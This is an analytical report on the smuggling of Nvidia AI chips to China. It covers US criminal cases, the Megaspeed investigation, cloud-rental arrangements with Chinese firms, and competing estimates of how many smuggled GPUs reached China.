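Prosecutors charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods. They charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, with conspiring to violate export controls. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled GPUs and agreed that these inspectors should be told not to mention China.

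### The Florida case

In November 2025 the Department of Justice announced charges against four men who had allegedly sent GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand since September 2023. Prosecutors say the men used a Tampa company called Janford Realtor as a front, and that it had never completed a property deal. Fortune (2025) reports that the chips left from Alabama.

*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that prosecutors told the court 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, enough for only 50 eight-GPU servers. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 separate H200s.

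A seller does not need special knowledge of export law to ask why an estate agent wants hundreds of data-centre GPUs. Sellers can skip such questions more easily when orders are small, since a few dozen servers at a time would not stand out in a large company's sales.

Gerut also describes a case in which a seller's compliance controls stopped a purchase. In October 2023 a man in Atlanta allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, and his group supplied false papers for buyers in Thailand. After that order was stopped, a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. In March 2026 US authorities accused the man and two others of conspiring to smuggle goods and violate export controls.

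### What the cases have in common

The cases share most of five elements, and for each there is a document or a visit that should have revealed the problem.

| Element | Example | What should have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer with no need for the goods | A dormant company in Texas; a property firm in Florida | The seller's visit to the buyer, its accounts, and its data-centre lease and power contract |
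| A false end-user statement | Company-1 named as the user of servers meant for China | Confirmation from the owner of the data centre, followed by a visit to see the servers running |
| An intermediate country | Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Import and re-export declarations there, and a BIS end-use check soon after delivery |
| A new description of the goods | GPUs declared as adapters | The US export filing compared with the original invoice, or a customs inspection |
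| A last leg to China, sometimes through Hong Kong | Hsu's chips, flown from Singapore | The air waybill and export declaration for the final flight |

Hong Kong is the least certain of these stops. Its role is well documented in Operation Gatekeeper, where one bill of lading named a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient, but public accounts of the other three cases mostly give only China as the destination. US chip controls apply to Hong Kong as well as to mainland China, so stopping there does not make a shipment legal. Hong Kong is still useful in practice because it has a huge ordinary trade in electronics and its authorities do not enforce US export controls.

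Nearly every document in these cases came from the people under suspicion. The buyer supplied the end-user statement and the lease, and the exporter described its own cargo. A seller learns little from collecting more of these documents, because someone willing to forge one can forge others. The landlord, the power company and the bank have much less reason to lie, but the sellers do not appear to have asked them.

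Outside checks matter even more when the seller's own staff are involved. In a separate case in Taiwan, prosecutors charged one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

The cases are also a biased sample. Investigators found these schemes because someone informed on them, a shipment looked odd or a customer grew too fast. Smugglers who use a real data-centre company and order modest quantities would leave fewer traces, so the crude front companies in Texas and Florida may not be typical of the trade.

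### The price gap that pays for the risk

Smuggling is profitable because export controls keep Nvidia's chips scarce in China, while buyers in Malaysia or the United States can get them at the ordinary price. This difference supports a grey market, meaning resale outside the manufacturer's approved channels. Greg Thomas, whose firm ChainSentry monitors that market, told Gerut that "the money is just too good". Matthew Kelly, a defendant in the $170 million case, allegedly wrote in a draft sales pitch that each order could earn millions in profit.

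The price gap does not have to be very large. Suppose a smuggler buys H100 servers at $281,000 and the authorities seize one in five. To deliver four servers he has to buy five, so he breaks even on the hardware at about $351,000 for each one delivered, 25 percent above cost. In general, if *s* is the share seized:

break-even price = purchase price ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the authorities seize one in ten smuggled servers, smugglers have to raise the price by only 11 percent to recover the loss, but if half are seized, they have to double it. Freight, false paperwork and brokers' fees add to their costs. Unless seizures are frequent, they make smuggled servers more expensive without making the trade unprofitable.

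The people who run a front company may not bear the loss if agents seize the goods. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China and paid the supplier $53 million. The Chinese side apparently funded almost the whole purchase, so it would lose most of the money. The front company needs little capital and can work for a fee. Its owner risks prison, while the customers in China are mostly beyond the reach of US courts. The maximum sentence is 10 years in Hsu's case and 20 years for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the charge that Liaw and Yuan face.

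A Chinese company's alternatives limit what it will pay for smuggled servers. It can buy Chinese chips, rent Nvidia chips abroad or, since January 2026, try to buy H200s under a US licence. Nvidia also says it provides no service or support for smuggled systems, which makes them worth less than lawful ones, especially in a large cluster where parts fail regularly. Licensed H200 sales should therefore reduce the premium on smuggled H100s and H200s, though they are less useful to a buyer who wants a B200 or B300. The November 2026 rule may raise prices, since a company that can no longer rent the chips it wants has more reason to buy smuggled ones.

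## Cloud companies, hidden owners and rented computing power

A smuggler with a real data centre would pass most of the checks that should have caught the front companies in Texas and Florida. Cloud companies rent out computing power, so they have an ordinary reason to buy thousands of GPUs at once, and they can show an inspector leases, power contracts and running servers. If such a company installed two-thirds of the GPUs it bought and sent the rest to China, an inspector would see a working business and could find the shortfall only by counting every GPU and comparing the total with sales records.

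Counting the servers does not show who uses them. A cloud company's customers can change from month to month without any hardware moving, but the end-user statement describes the buyer on the day of the order. Until November 2026, the company generally had no duty to tell the seller or BIS when a new customer logged in from China.

Ownership is also hard to check. The headquarters test depends on the identity of the buyer's ultimate parent, but a company register lists only the legal owners and may not include whoever supplies the money or gives the instructions.

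All of these difficulties arise in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia in under three years. The US Justice Department is running a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but has not charged the company, which denies wrongdoing.

### From 7Road to Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and changed its name in March 2023, according to a CNN investigation in Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. China's central government and several local governments are among the owners of the Chinese parent, 7Road, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). 7Road sold the Singapore business to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company.

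Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director. She had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road. The first sale therefore transferred Megaspeed from a Chinese parent to someone who had worked for one of that parent's investors.

A second sale followed in November 2023, to a shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The US headquarters test took effect the same month. The timing suggests the sellers had the test in mind, but it doesn't prove the sale was a sham. US law does not stop a Chinese owner from genuinely selling a company to a Singaporean.

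Reporters who looked for Tan had little success. In *The Megaspeed Mystery*, Cheong and Lim (2025) traced the address of the shell company, Monster Investment, to a co-working space where the receptionist had no record of it. The New York Times traced an address to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told the newspaper that Tan was never in the office, most of the directors were in China and most of the clients were Chinese. Tan has since spoken publicly as chief executive, saying in November 2026 that Megaspeed had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to verify its compliance.

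C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks through public records, found that Megaspeed had ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. An ultimate beneficial owner is a person who ultimately controls or profits from a company, whoever's name is on the shares. A tie to China would not by itself trigger the licence requirement, as a Chinese parent company would. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owner was based outside China. C4ADS and Nvidia could both be right, since a Singaporean can hold all the shares in a company that other people control.

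If Megaspeed has its headquarters or parent company in China, every restricted chip it has received since 17 November 2023 needed a US licence. Investigators could therefore find a violation even if no server ever left Malaysia.

Alice Huang's position is also in dispute. She left the board in November 2023 but continued to call herself chief executive, and Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025. Singapore's home affairs ministry found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence, but barred her from returning because she had given inaccurate information "to downplay her role". By contrast, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official in 2026 that she was less important than she claimed.

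US officials also suspect her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing calls a groundless smear. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion.

### Who paid for the GPUs

At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times as much.

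Much of Megaspeed's money seems to have come from its main customer, Alibaba. UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba subsidiaries lent Megaspeed money in June 2024. Internal documents reviewed by Reuters list much larger sums, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a repost of the Reuters investigation, names the customer as Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

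Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system, so these were probably full racks of 72 GPUs. If so, the 615 systems would hold about 44,000 GPUs. The systems were for rental in data centres outside China, and the documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

A cloud company can lawfully build for a large customer that pays in advance. But the arrangement makes the Singaporean buyer look less independent, because the customer supplied the capital and its demand determined the order. A seller who had asked how a company with $5.7 million planned to pay for billions of dollars of servers would have learned of Alibaba's role early on.

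### The purchases and the missing GPUs

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. That June it began receiving servers, mostly from Aivres, the Californian server maker. One early shipment, worth $25.4 million and flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, contained H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China until BIS restricted it in late 2023. Over the course of a year, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments worth nearly $2 billion in total. Its address on the shipping records was a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign over the door.

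The servers went to real data centres. In *MegaSpeed*, a short review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel say they tracked a "massive buildout" by MegaSpeed across Malaysia but could not get access to its cloud service to test it.

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's site at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Servers can be left in boxes because their building isn't ready, as Jensen Huang later told the Senate, or so that they can be shipped elsewhere after an inspection. US officials suspected that some of the equipment had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times.

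Megaspeed made most of its GPU purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. In May, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. These dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, described in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

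Nvidia has given several accounts of this halt. In October 2025 it told The New York Times that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, without explaining why. The next month it said it had asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. Teter told the White House official in 2026 that Nvidia had stopped because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, but that publicity began in October 2025, four months after the June date in the joint statement. Jensen Huang's testimony about the boxes Nvidia could not open fits that date better.

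Deliveries continued after the halt. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg cites in The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. The chips were worth $787 million. A server maker may have filled an earlier order from its own stock. If so, a "no sell" list that covers only Nvidia's sales is a weak restriction, because Nvidia rarely sells to the end user.

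In the same month, Nvidia said that all the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were where they should be. It had visited 12 data centres belonging to eight companies in three countries and sent the results to BIS. But Bloomberg compared Nvidia's tally with trade records and found it 50,000 GPUs short. Two of the eight data-centre companies also said they had none of Megaspeed's hardware.

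Megaspeed's recorded imports from its launch to November 2025 came to at least 136,000 GPUs, which implies that Nvidia counted about 86,000. The true count would be about 68,500 if the GB300s that arrived in November came too late for Bloomberg's comparison. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a Cryptopolitan summary of Bloomberg's findings, fits the lower figure better. It reports that Blackwell GPUs made up more than half of the imports, but that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them in the data centres. Fewer than 68,000 of the imported GPUs were therefore older models, and adding a few thousand Blackwells would not bring the total to 86,000.

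When Bloomberg asked about the gap in December 2025, Nvidia said it had since found the missing hardware in other warehouses. It would not say how many GPUs were there, describing the total only as "substantially" all of them. Nvidia promised to visit again but has repeatedly declined to say whether it did. Its statement that it has found no evidence of diversion may be sincere, but nobody outside the company can check it without numbers from the warehouses.

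### How the totals fit together

Press reports in 2026 gave much larger figures, though the various totals measure different things. The Information reported that Alice Huang's companies had moved at least 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $7.5 billion, to China since 2023, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia*.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
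|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Shipments to Speedmatrix, June 2024 to June 2025 | Trade records in The New York Times |
| $4.6 billion; 136,000 GPUs | Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, 2023 to November 2025 | Customs records, as summarised by Thairath Online |
| About 86,000 GPUs | Nvidia's tally of Megaspeed's hardware | Inferred from the shortfall in The Business Times |
| $7.5 billion; 240,000 GPUs | Purchases by a wider group of companies | The Information's estimate, as reported by Mint |
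| $13.3 billion | Megaspeed contracts in 2024 and 2025 | Internal documents, as reported by Head Topics |

The wider group includes Shanghai Century Litong, a Chinese company with links to Alice Huang's sister. Mint's breakdown of the $7.5 billion attributes $4.6 billion to Megaspeed and $2 billion to Speedmatrix, which leaves about $0.9 billion for Century Litong. But Speedmatrix is a Megaspeed subsidiary and was the importer for Megaspeed's purchases in Malaysia. If the $4.6 billion already includes Speedmatrix's shipments, the total is about $5.5 billion, which at the same average price would buy around 180,000 GPUs instead of 240,000.

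Even the lower number is a poor estimate of how many GPUs reached China, because it includes everything the companies bought, and Nvidia says it saw tens of thousands of Megaspeed's GPUs in Southeast Asia. The most specific evidence of diversion is the shortfall of about 50,000, minus whatever Nvidia found in the warehouses. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Huang had at least one rack of Blackwell chips. It is unclear how the rack got there.

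The $13.3 billion is a total of contract values from documents covering customer deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment orders. It could count the same server twice, once when Megaspeed ordered it and again when Apex paid the deposit. Some of the contracts may not have led to deliveries.

### The investigation stalls

Singapore police detained Alice Huang for questioning in the summer of 2025. Teter then telephoned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, to ask whether BIS had been involved, which it had not. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that in the following weeks BIS staff received orders to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, and not to mention Megaspeed in external communications. Bloomberg could not establish whether Teter had asked for such restrictions. BIS says it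 conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it consults officials to answer their questions and provide information.

In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work on the case, and BIS made no further progress. A pause can protect a criminal investigation, but this one also left Megaspeed without any trade restriction specific to the company for about another year, even though Treasury officials wanted for months to put it on the Entity List.

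On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said it had never diverted restricted chips. A listing does not require proof of a violation, so this one doesn't establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

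Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia's chips. His reason was that TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and the Commerce Department had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends US control to more goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* convincingly replies that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide. The omission therefore matters mainly for chips below the rule's performance threshold. For more powerful chips, the listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence, but it does not recover servers that Megaspeed already has.

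### Renting without moving the hardware

If Megaspeed is not itself a Chinese company, most of what it says it does would have been lawful even with Alibaba as its only large customer. The export rules covered deliveries of chips, and a customer who rents computing power does not have chips delivered to it.

The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison used the same arrangement on a smaller scale. It bought 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs from Aivres for about $100 million, after Aivres helped it sign up the Shanghai start-up INF Tech as a customer. The racks were running by October 2025. INF Tech was to use them to train models for finance and scientific research, and says it does no military work. The details come from a Wall Street Journal investigation described in PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*.

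PC Gamer almost certainly misread the deal when it wrote that the servers went to China. Export lawyers told the Journal that the deal complied with US rules, which would not be true if Blackwell racks had been delivered to Shanghai without a licence. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, defended the deal as a service to a customer outside Indonesia, which also implies that the hardware stayed in Indonesia.

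Aivres, which supplied both Indosat and Megaspeed, has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server company that has been on the Entity List since 2023 over its work on supercomputers for the Chinese military. The New York Times, citing the data firm WireScreen, calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, while the Journal reported that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. If the Journal's figure is right, that stake would be too small to bring Aivres under the suspended rule on firms at least half owned by listed organisations, even if the rule were in force. Aivres is based in California, so a chip sold to it there has not yet left the United States. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips freely, although Nvidia could not sell to Inspur without a licence.

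Aolani, another of Aivres's customers, planned to serve ByteDance, the Chinese group behind TikTok. A data centre known as A201 is due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, and its operator expects to supply a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

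Across Johor, Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The figure covers space and electricity for all uses, including ordinary storage and web services, so it does not measure these companies' share of restricted GPUs. It does mean that Chinese tenants are central to Johor's data-centre business, and that Malaysia would lose a great deal if they left.

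These deals were generally lawful before 19 November 2026, but BIS's contested reading of the 2023 rule creates an important uncertainty. INF Tech was already a customer when Indosat bought its racks. On BIS's reading, the purchase needed a licence if INF Tech was going to use more than half of the racks' computing power, regardless of what the lawyers thought at the time. The November 2026 rule removes much of this doubt for new shipments by requiring a data centre that serves Chinese companies to have a licence for its chips if it exceeds 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

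### The argument over rented computing power

Critics of rental point out that the controls exist to limit China's computing power, and that a model is equally capable whether it is trained in Johor or Shanghai. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that the customer can copy home over the network. Senator Maria Cantwell made this complaint in a November 2026 letter that cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, compared the situation to that of a driver who is not allowed to buy a Ferrari but can rent one and do whatever he likes with it.

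Nvidia and others who defend renting out computing power reply that the customer never owns the chips. The hardware stays in a country where US officials can ask to inspect it, and the supplier can end the service. Nvidia also argues that serving foreign customers helps keep American technology in the lead. A Chinese company that can rent has less reason to pay smugglers or switch to Chinese chips.

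The Japanese company Datasection has about 15,000 Blackwell GPUs, most of them reserved for the Chinese group Tencent for three years, but it can end the contracts if US rules change. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, which summarises a Financial Times report, quotes the company as saying that it could easily find other customers and would at worst have to stop work for about a week. Datasection also said that a job which needed 5,000 B200s less than six months earlier now needed at least 10,000. If demand for computing power grows that fast, a customer that loses access will soon fall behind.

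Megaspeed would find it much harder to cut off its main customer. Alibaba's subsidiary had put down a deposit of $2.12 billion, which Megaspeed might have to return, and Megaspeed's managers may not be independent of China. Whether rented hardware remains under foreign control depends on who controls the cloud company, which is often the least certain fact about it. Governments can intervene if the company will not act. After the Entity List decision, Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven firms.

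A cut-off also has to come early enough to prevent the training. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in about two months. Tencent's 15,000 Blackwells are faster and more numerous, so even at a realistic speed, a three-year contract leaves time for several training runs of that size. Ending the contract in the third year would stop the next run and any service that still depended on the rented chips, but Tencent would keep the models it had already trained.

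Rental is therefore better for the United States than smuggling of the same GPUs, since a smuggled server can run for years with no supplier to switch it off, but worse than a Chinese company going without the computing power. How much computing power rental adds depends on what its customers would otherwise have done. A start-up like INF Tech might have struggled to obtain 32 racks of Blackwells inside China, whereas Alibaba has the money to try every way of getting computing power at once.

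## How many chips reach China

Estimates of smuggling exclude rented hardware because it stays outside China. The most detailed, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power but only about 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, they would make up more than half of China's.

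These figures are estimates from a model, because nobody has been able to count the chips. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result. Epoch AI made one estimate from the chips that left the lawful supply chain and another from the chips on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two results should be similar.

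### Starting from the alleged diversions

Epoch AI began with a list of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, together almost 90 percent of the total.

The model then discounts the doubtful allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs, reached China. It also cuts the total by about a fifth because some reports may be false or exaggerated.

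Finally, the model scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, using a median detection rate of about 25 percent. This rate is the weakest input because nobody has measured it. Epoch AI based it partly on research into detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other kinds, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Epoch AI gives the 90 percent range for the detection rate as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

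A simplified version of the calculation is:

total smuggled = alleged amount × share that is accurate ÷ share detected

The table shows the effect of the detection rate. The middle column includes every alleged amount in full. The last column uses the midpoint of each discount. It includes three-quarters of the Supermicro amount, half of the Megaspeed amount and all of the rest, then subtracts a fifth of the total, which leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents.

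| Share detected | Total from all 282,000 alleged | Total from the discounted 153,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

With a detection rate of 60 percent, the discounted total would be about 255,000, so the choice between Epoch AI's two ranges mostly affects the low end of the estimate. Errors in the detection rate matter far more at the high end. If investigators detect 10 percent of smuggling instead of 25 percent, the discounted total rises by about 900,000.

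Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 530,000, less than half of the 1.1 million you get by dividing all the allegations by 25 percent. The discounts explain most of the difference. The rest is probably because the model draws every input at random, and the median of the results need not equal the result of using the midpoint of each input.

Two cases account for much of the total, so revising either one changes it a lot. Nvidia says it has since found Megaspeed's missing hardware in warehouses. If that is true of all 50,000 GPUs, the discounted total at a 25 percent detection rate drops from 610,000 to about 430,000.

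Epoch AI's count of about 80,000 GPUs in the Supermicro case, half of them B200s, also looks high. That would be 10,000 eight-GPU servers for $2.5 billion, or $250,000 each, less than the $281,000 that Earthmade allegedly paid for each server with older H100s. At $400,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy only 50,000 GPUs, and the discounted total would fall by about a fifth.

### Starting from the sellers in China

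The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles in a year. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and can be counted. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them and spoke to 11. One seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

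For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers each handled between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of those ranges (the square root of the two ends multiplied together) are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, for a total of 120,000 chips. Because some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling without a visible seller, Epoch AI assumes that only about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through the market that reporters can see. Dividing by 0.82 to include the rest gives roughly 146,000 chips.

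The range for 2025 is wider, from 20 to 200 sellers, because reporters published less that year about how many sellers there were. Epoch AI also allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips during those months, and that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth.

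This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the method multiplies two uncertain quantities, the number of sellers and the volume per seller, and some simulations draw high values for both. Sellers also have reasons to exaggerate their stock, and two of them may be offering the same servers.

### Combining the two methods

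Epoch AI takes a weighted average of the two results in each round of the simulation, giving more weight to the diversion method because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the other method's 700,000 than to the diversion method's 530,000, because both methods occasionally produce very high totals that raise the average more than the lowest totals can lower it.

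The combined range is probably too narrow. Its lower end of 290,000 is above the lower end of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging raises the lower end in this way when the two methods' errors tend to cancel out. But these methods could easily be wrong in the same direction, because both rely on some of the same journalism and on the same group's judgement about what remains hidden.

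### Other estimates, and the difference between chips and computing power

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first of these models. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model simulates two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on. US officials later suspected Megaspeed of using the second route.

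As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, extends the CNAS figure to 2025 and estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, with a 90 percent range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its median for 2025 was 240,000 until news of the Supermicro indictment raised it 30 percent to 312,000, which suggests that another large case could raise it by a similar amount.

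Epoch AI converted the three estimates to the same units:

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI based much of its seller method on the CNAS model, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

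Chip counts and H100-equivalents diverge because the mix of chips changed. Measured by 8-bit operations per second, an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half. CNAS assumed that a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, so its total is lower in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks that by 2025 about half were B200s or B300s. It estimates that the number of chips rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled. ChinaTalk mistakenly treated the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100-equivalents. With Epoch AI's conversion, its two-year total would be about 415,000 H100-equivalents.

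Like TPP, H100-equivalents don't measure memory. The H20 counts as about 15 percent of an H100, but it has fast memory and is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

### Evidence since April 2026

*Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's research index, summarises a September 2026 comparison of Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

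The comparison is useful because it does not depend on indictments or sellers' claims. A smuggler who lies to Malaysian or American officials has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, since the import breaks no Chinese export control. Epoch AI's Supermicro figures imply a price of about $31,000 per GPU. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 GPUs, or roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for all routes. But trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. One country may record where goods were made and the other where they were last shipped from, and goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may never appear as exports.

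C4ADS traced individual shipments, some through Vietnam and India, in six months of government records. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

The congressional hearings of December 2026 did not establish how many chips went to China either. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, argues that finding this out was their most important purpose, and that Huang "could not, or would not" say.

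### The lawful supply

China also gets computing power lawfully, by importing chips, making its own and renting abroad. ChinaTalk estimated all of these alongside smuggling:

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
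| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

By these figures, smuggled chips provided about a quarter of the computing power inside China, but only about a sixth of the total when chips rented abroad are included. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is unconvincing because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one data centre, and the customer only has to send the training data and collect the result.

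The lawful imports in the table predate the H200 licences. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies had asked for 3.4 million. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent got permission for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

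The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to BIS. These chips are less advanced than the B200s and B300s in the smuggling cases. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, and no chip under the limit can have a TPP more than about a third higher. If exporters had delivered all 879,000 chips, China would have gained between about 880,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

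Exporters delivered only a small part of the chips the US approved for sale to China. In May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences, as FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports.

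Sales then picked up. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of revenue from H200s sold to China in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. If each chip cost $25,000 to $35,000, that was roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia has since halted all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

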